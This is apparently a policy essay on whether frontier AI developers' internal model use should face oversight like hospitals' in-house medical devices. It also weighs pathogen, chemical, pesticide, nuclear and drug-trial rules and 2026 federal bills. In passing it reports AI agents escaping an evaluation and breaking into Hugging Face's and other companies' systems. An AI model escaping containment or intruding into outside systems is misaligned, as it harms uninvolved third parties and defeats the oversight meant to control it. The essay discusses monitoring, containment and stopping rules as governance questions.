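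Patel's answer, as summarised in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), is that a developer that can't stop users from doing harm with a model definitely shouldn't use it to build a more powerful one. This argument is persuasive if the worry is that the model itself is untrustworthy. It is weaker if the model behaves well but would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because a few vetted researchers may be able to use it safely when millions of strangers could not. Public use also creates dangers that internal research doesn't, though it tests some of the ones that internal research does.

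Foreign competitors might also benefit, because they could study a released model or train their own models on its answers, gaining part of the advantage that an American developer now keeps to itself. Maheshwari and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for much the same reason. Brinton thinks his rule would still let the United States keep its lead over China without badly hurting the companies' revenue, but he does not expect it to slow AI development enough by itself.

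Restricting release alone could widen the gap. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public access unless developers also delay development and internal use. It mentions American export controls that delayed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable, and Anthropic's own decision to withhold another model, Mythos. If a government delays a release for safety reasons but doesn't restrict internal use, customers and independent testers can't use the model, while the company can still use it to accelerate research.

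### Federal proposals in December 2026

None of these restrictions is federal law, and Congress has mostly considered milder ones. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft would adopt transparency rules similar to SB 53 and RAISE. It would also give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a budget of $100 million a year. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* adds that the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Such a law could therefore displace state duties on internal use without fully replacing them.

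Other bills focus on disclosure and monitoring. One, reported in September, would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how AI systems develop later models. Representative George Whitesides's office presents it as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Monitoring could help CAISI build the expertise that regulators lack, but it would not by itself stop a company from using a dangerous model.

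In October, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had released a framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue developers. Anthropic also drafted a federal bill that month. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised concerns about the bill's safety standards, compliance checks and effect on state law. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, instead proposes a joint House-Senate committee to act on automated AI research.

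The executive branch finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had not published it, so outsiders could not check whether it covers models that developers use only internally.

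## Does the medical precedent support oversight of internal AI?

Whatever Congress does with these proposals, legislators will have to decide whether a developer that keeps a model to itself should be free of the duties that come with release. The medical experience bears on that decision through an argument with four premises:

1. A tool can harm people even if its maker never sells it.
2. Outsiders examine unsold tools less than tools on the market.
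3. Device law permits this where the tool operates on a small scale, meets a need that the market does not, belongs to an institution with a duty of care and other supervision, and can harm only a confined group.
4. Frontier developers meet few of these conditions when they use their own models.

If all four are true, frontier developers have a weak claim to an unconditional exemption, but they might still deserve a conditional one, like the exemption for European hospitals. This argument is a reconstruction. Kwon and Casper also see gaps in the oversight of internal use, but they compare it with nuclear plants and drug trials, not with in-house devices.

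An exemption makes sense only where a rule would otherwise apply. The MDR applies to hospitals' internal use of a device because it counts that use as putting the device into service. AI law has no equally clear default, so a developer can argue that it needs no exemption because the law doesn't cover internal use. Kwon and Casper respond that developers already need safety and security measures when they release comparable models, and should not avoid them by keeping a model internal. This argument is persuasive for duties to guard against theft or loss of control, which matter at least as much inside the company, but much less so for duties that protect customers, since an internal model has no customers.

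### Unsold tools can still harm people

It is easy to prove that unsold tools can cause harm, but this does little to justify oversight. A spreadsheet or a factory jig can also hurt someone, and no sensible legislator would require a technical file for each. The case for oversight depends on how often unsold tools cause harm and how badly, and the medical evidence on both is thin. The AI evidence covers a much shorter period but is more direct. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can damage a third party's systems, so medical examples such as sepsis scores are not needed to establish that.

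The medical precedent is more useful for showing why AI tools fail. The University of Pennsylvania's cancer model got worse during the pandemic although nobody had attacked it. An internal AI tool, such as an automatic grader, might similarly stop working properly after researchers change the tasks it grades. Rules written only for misbehaving agents would not cover such failures.

### Outsiders examine unsold tools less

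There are counterexamples. The San Diego team checked its sepsis model closely, while Epic sold a weak one. Frontier developers have also let METR study their internal models. But METR needed each developer's consent, whereas researchers whose hospital had bought Epic's model could test it without Epic's consent.

A better objection is that sale is the wrong dividing line. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by their tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use them too. The paper deliberately departs from the definition used by Kwon and Casper and by Stix and colleagues, because that definition leaves out released models that do safety-critical work inside the company. The July intrusion supports the task-based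 definition, since one of the models involved was already on sale.

According to European guidance from the MDCG, Article 5(5) applies when a hospital changes the intended purpose of a purchased device for its own use. The outside assessment covered the old purpose and may be of little help with the new one. Similarly, a developer might give a released model permission to edit its training code. Customers never see that use, and people who tested the public version have not examined it. So the premise holds, but it is more accurate to say that outsiders examine unsold *uses* less.

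### Device law permits this under certain conditions

Only two of the conditions in this premise come directly from Article 5(5), which excludes industrial-scale manufacture and requires an unmet need. The others are interpretations. The article does not mention a duty of care. It requires the maker to be a health institution, and MDCG notes that this includes laboratories and public health institutes that never treat patients directly. The ban on transfers suggests that legislators wanted to confine any harm, but the article gives no reason for the ban.

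The premise also describes Europe much better than the United States. The American exemption for practitioners does not depend on scale or need, and enforcement discretion covered both national and hospital laboratories. A developer could therefore reasonably cite American law as a precedent for an exemption without conditions.

That precedent is a weak guide to policy because it is unclear whether anyone chose it on its merits. The FDA wanted to narrow the exemption, and the court that stopped it ruled only on what the statute meant, not on whether large laboratories should be exempt. Congress never endorsed the view that scale and need are irrelevant.

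Europe may be moving towards the American approach. Besides relaxing the conditions for hospitals, the Commission's proposal would extend the exemption for diagnostic tests to laboratories that make tests only for clinical trials, according to the comparison from LabMed. These laboratories serve research, so they resemble an AI developer more closely than a hospital ward does. But drug trials in the EU need authorisation under a separate regulation, so even this extension relies on supervision under other rules.

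Some of the people who work most closely with in-house devices have wanted tighter rules. IPEM, the professional body for medical physicists and engineers, responded to draft British guidance in *Health Institution Exemption* (2019) and saw a public health need for greater controls on what hospitals make for themselves. British law had far fewer conditions than the MDR at the time, and it still does. A lenient exemption is therefore poor evidence that the people who work under it think it is safe.

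### Frontier developers meet few of these conditions

The Belgian risk score runs in one intensive-care unit, whereas OpenAI had more than a thousand agents running in July. A developer could reply that it made only one model, and that running a laboratory's test on many specimens does not by itself make the test industrial. But unlike specimens, OpenAI's agents affected one another. They shared what they learned, so adding agents changed what the group could do.

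A developer could easily pass the literal test of unmet need, because nobody sells a model as good as its best one. But a hospital has to show that a group of patients has the need, and a purely economic reason does not count. A developer's lead over competitors is an economic reason. Safety research is a better reason because it benefits the public, but it would not justify staff using the model for anything else.

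A hospital owes a duty of care to each patient, and its staff and laboratories also answer to other supervisors. An AI company has no comparable duty to outsiders beyond not injuring them carelessly. SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice already attach conditions to internal use, so a developer that cites them as its other supervision has accepted that its exemption is conditional.

Harm from a ward tool falls on patients the hospital can identify, whereas the July intrusion reached companies that had no part in the test. This difference affects who can pay for an accident. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR, requires commercial manufacturers to have enough financial cover for claims over defective devices, in proportion to the risk, device type and company size. Article 5(5) exempts hospitals from this duty. The exemption is tolerable if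 a hospital's tool can injure only its own patients. It would be much harder to defend for a developer whose model could cause losses on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic.

Some internal AI passes these tests. For example, researchers might train a small model to misbehave so that they can study it, and run it on machines with no outside connection. The scale is small, the purpose is scientific and any harm would probably stay in the laboratory. The argument applies to highly capable models with broad access to code, computing power and the internet, and has little force against this kind of research.

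A developer's internal tools, unlike a hospital's, treat no patients, which weakens the case for product-style rules. A medical device has an intended purpose and a group of patients, so a regulator can check whether it works as intended for those patients. A research agent has neither, and it could complete every task that staff give it while also breaking into another company's servers, which a performance check would miss. Rules for internal AI would have to deal more with permissions, monitoring and containment than with how well the model works.

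Having no patients does not strengthen a developer's claim to an exemption. A patient has a relationship with the hospital and can complain to it, but outsiders harmed by a developer's internal AI may not know whom to complain to. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose agents had attacked it.

### The case for leaving internal use alone

An opponent of oversight can accept most of the medical history and argue that it counts against oversight of internal AI. For decades, laboratories and hospitals built tools with little outside review. Patients got tests for inherited cancer risk and possibly better treatment for sepsis, and researchers documented few injuries.

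Stricter conditions then caused other problems. The European federation for laboratory medicine (EFLM) argues that the restrictions in Article 5(5) of the IVDR have particularly harmed in-house tests for rare diseases and precision cancer treatment. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) reports concerns that certification is too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and in-house devices, and that this discourages innovation. On this reading, regulators should let developers use their own models freely and step in if harm appears.

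Both associations speak for people who make or use such devices, so they have an interest in lighter rules. Their complaint is still plausible, because a laboratory has to spread the fixed cost of paperwork for a rare-disease test over very few patients. But EANM also credits the MDR with improving patient safety and wants to keep a robust framework, so its position is an argument for making the conditions on in-house tools cheaper to meet, not for removing them.

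The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence for either side, because nobody looked for injuries systematically. A case for overseeing internal AI that depended on the medical harm record would therefore be weak.

The benefits are a stronger argument for an exemption, but they go to different people in the two cases. In a hospital, the patients who bear the risk of a lightly reviewed test are mostly the ones who need it. When a developer uses a model internally, the company works faster while outsiders bear part of the risk. The public may benefit later from better products, and a developer could fairly say that restricting internal use would delay them.

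The burden of documentation differs too. SB 53's main duties apply only to large companies, which have the resources to document their strongest models. A hospital laboratory with forty rare tests and two spare staff may not be able to document every test.

The weakest part of the opponents' position is their proposal to wait for harm to appear, because it depends on regulators being able to tighten the rules later. The FDA's experience with laboratory tests suggests that this gets harder as more institutions rely on an exemption.

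### Article 5(5) for an internal research model

Suppose a developer trains a model that writes training code and launches experiments, and doesn't plan to release it. The table shows the hospital conditions adapted to that model.

| Condition for a hospital | Version for the developer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only a health institution qualifies | None, because being an AI company implies no special duty to the people at risk | Fails |
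| The device meets the safety requirements in Annex I, or the hospital justifies any gaps | The model meets a published safety standard, or the developer justifies any gaps | Needs a new measure |
| No transfer to another legal entity | The model's weights stay in the company, and its agents enter outside systems only with the owner's permission | Carries over, with an addition |
| Appropriate quality management | A named person approves changes, and logs show which version did which work | Carries over |
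| No equivalent device on the market | The developer explains why a weaker or already released model would not do | Reverses |
| Information and justification on request | The same, plus a notice to the regulator that the model exists | Carries over, with an addition |
| Public declaration | The developer's name, a label for the model, its main uses and any unmet safety requirements | Carries over |
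| Technical file | The training process, computing power, tools, permissions, test results and forbidden uses | Carries over |
| Making the device according to the file | The version and permissions in use match the file | Carries over, but frequent retraining makes it harder |
| Review of experience and corrective action | One team reviews all incidents, near misses and monitoring alerts, and corrects the causes | Carries over |
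| No manufacture on an industrial scale | A threshold for the computing power that the model uses inside the company | Needs a new measure |

The condition on equivalent devices would have the opposite effect if applied to internal AI, because a developer could most easily meet it for its most capable model, which is also likely to be the most dangerous. The developer should instead have to explain why it needs that much capability. If a released model could do the job almost as well, staff should use that model, since outsiders have had a chance to find its faults.

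The technical file is much easier to adapt. Charnock and colleagues list several items that would suit it, such as how long agents run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the developer has stress-tested its safeguards. They suggest that developers report benchmark scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. This would help keep the file current, but an inspector would still need the logs to confirm that it describes the version in use.

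A public declaration is riskier for a developer than for a hospital, because competitors could learn from it that a large training run had succeeded. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model relates to released ones, and publish this after a short delay. They also worry that if one company publicly shifted a lot of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. Delaying publication by some weeks seems a reasonable compromise. If developers could wait until release, they would never have to publish this information for a model they keep internal.

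A regulator learns very little from counting copies of software, so scale needs a new measure. For a hospital device, MDCG lets authorities ask how many units the hospital made and why it needed that many. The nearest equivalent for a model is probably inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. Kwon and Casper mention a threshold for cumulative inference compute as one possible trigger for legal duties. They think it would be harder to game than a test based on what the model does, but might not track risk well.

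Charnock and colleagues would instead have developers disclose the share of their internal inference that goes to internally deployed models. This share doesn't show how much inference those models run. If two developers each devote 60% of their internal inference to such models, one might be using 1,000 processors for this and the other 100,000. A total is therefore better for deciding who has to comply, while a rising share is a useful sign that a company is coming to depend on its internal models.

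Neither figure measures what a system is permitted to do. A small model that approves changes to training code could do more damage than a thousand agents summarising papers, so a compute threshold should not be the only trigger. Kwon and Casper's functional criteria would cover the small model. The criteria are whether the company relies on the system for consequential work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would find these harder to verify than compute, but the duties could apply to a developer that met either the compute threshold or the functional criteria.

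The safety standard is the hardest part of the medical precedent to apply to frontier AI. Annex I gives a hospital and its inspector the same list of safety requirements. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, so for now a developer would mostly be declaring that it meets a standard it wrote itself.

Legislators would also have to decide what happens when a developer breaks a condition. A hospital that does so takes on a manufacturer's full duties. The EU equivalent would be to treat the internal model as if the developer had placed it on the market. A developer that had signed the Code of Practice would then have to produce the detailed Model Report. SB 53 and RAISE have no such fallback. Without one, the rewritten conditions would be paperwork duties enforced only by fines, and a rich company might prefer paying the fines to complying.

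### Pathogens, chemicals and pesticides

Writers on internal AI have mostly looked to other industries. Stix and colleagues reviewed the pre-release rules for seven kinds of product: biological agents and toxins, new chemicals, new pesticides, research reactors, experimental aircraft, new drugs and new medical devices. They then concentrated on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides, because an incident in those industries could have a high impact, reach widely, spread quickly and be difficult to remedy. They moved aircraft and reactors to an appendix because accidents there tend to be more localised, and did not write up drugs or medical devices.

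These criteria fit the dangers that most worry Stix and colleagues, loss of control over an AI system and a secret concentration of power. But choosing a precedent to match the expected danger settles much of the argument in advance. Somebody who expects internal AI to fail like a badly tested ward tool would choose medical devices and arrive at much lighter rules. The July intrusion falls between a faulty ward tool and an escaped pathogen. It spread across companies within days, which no sepsis score could do, but the companies contained it and repaired the damage, which may not be possible with a pathogen.

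Stix and colleagues also selected only cases in which a regulator already oversees use before release, so their examples can show what such oversight looks like but not how common it is among dangerous industries. American in-house tests would have been a counterexample. The chapter also describes legal requirements without examining whether laboratories and manufacturers meet them. They may not, given the Belgian finding that hospitals barely knew the conditions that applied to them.

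The rules on pathogens show that legal duties can begin with possession. In the United States, nobody may hold certain dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus, without registering with the federal health department. Applicants need plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and must undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. A similar AI rule would avoid arguments over whether a company has "deployed" a model or "put it into service". But the health department works from a list of known agents, while a developer may not know what a new model can do until it has been trained. An AI rule would have to use a threshold of computing power or capability instead of a list.

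Chemical law has a more precise research exemption than any in device law. A manufacturer can develop a new substance without the usual notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it makes the substance solely for research and makes no more than is reasonably necessary for that research. The manufacturer must still assess the health risks and notify everyone who might be exposed, including its employees. If it uses any of the substance for another commercial purpose, it loses the exemption. An AI version would let a developer experiment on a new model but would end once staff used the model for ordinary company work.

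The EPA's rules on test marketing, a limited release before full sale, suggest another way to measure scale. The applicant states the maximum quantity it will make, how many people will receive or be exposed to the substance, and how long the test will last. It must stay within those limits. An AI developer could declare a ceiling on computing power, users and permissions for each internal model. The regulator would not need a single threshold that suited every model, but it would need the expertise to reject a ceiling that was far too high.

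Pesticide and aircraft rules are better precedents for governing tests. A company needs an EPA permit before it tests a new pesticide, and must submit the results of appropriate earlier tests on toxicity and environmental effects. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate to test-fly a new aircraft, and may fly it only in designated areas. The in-house medical exemption has no such requirements, though device law has separate rules for clinical investigations. OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation, so a rule on where and how developers may run dangerous tests looks at least as urgent as one on everyday use.

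All of these regimes require permission or set limits before the activity starts, or at least before it grows. The hospital exemption lets the maker start on its own judgement, provided it keeps records for an inspector. It can therefore support a duty to document internal models, but not a duty to license them. Anyone who wants licences has to rely on the rules for pathogens or pesticides instead, and show that internal AI is similarly dangerous.

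### Nuclear inspectors and drug trials

Under both hospital oversight and one-off permits, a regulator sees the tool only occasionally. Kwon and Casper's examples address this weakness. Inspectors at American nuclear plants have real-time access to monitoring data, whereas regulators might never inspect a hospital's in-house software. If a model changes every day, a regulator would learn far more from continuous access than from a file.

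A resident inspector at OpenAI might have seen the June alert after which staff let the evaluation continue, but might not have understood it any better than they did. Nuclear inspectors can compare a reactor with well-established operating limits, but nobody has equivalent limits for a group of AI agents. Because there are few frontier developers, training inspectors would be harder than finding enough of them. Kwon and Casper add that regulators in other high-risk industries have found ways to check sensitive information without making it public, which partly answers the companies' objection about trade secrets.

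Drug companies have to give the FDA detailed trial protocols before testing begins, and results while it continues. The advance protocol is the useful precedent for AI. If a developer had to state beforehand what it was testing, what would count as a warning sign and when it would stop, its staff would find it harder to explain a warning away. Some of the early warnings at OpenAI might have triggered such a stopping rule.

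The drug precedent is weaker for models that will never go on sale. A drug company has a strong reason to cooperate during trials, because it needs the FDA's approval to earn anything from the drug. A developer can profit from an internal model without applying for approval, so a regulator would have to rely on inspections and penalties from the start. The hospital exemption is a closer precedent, since a hospital also benefits from its tool without selling it.
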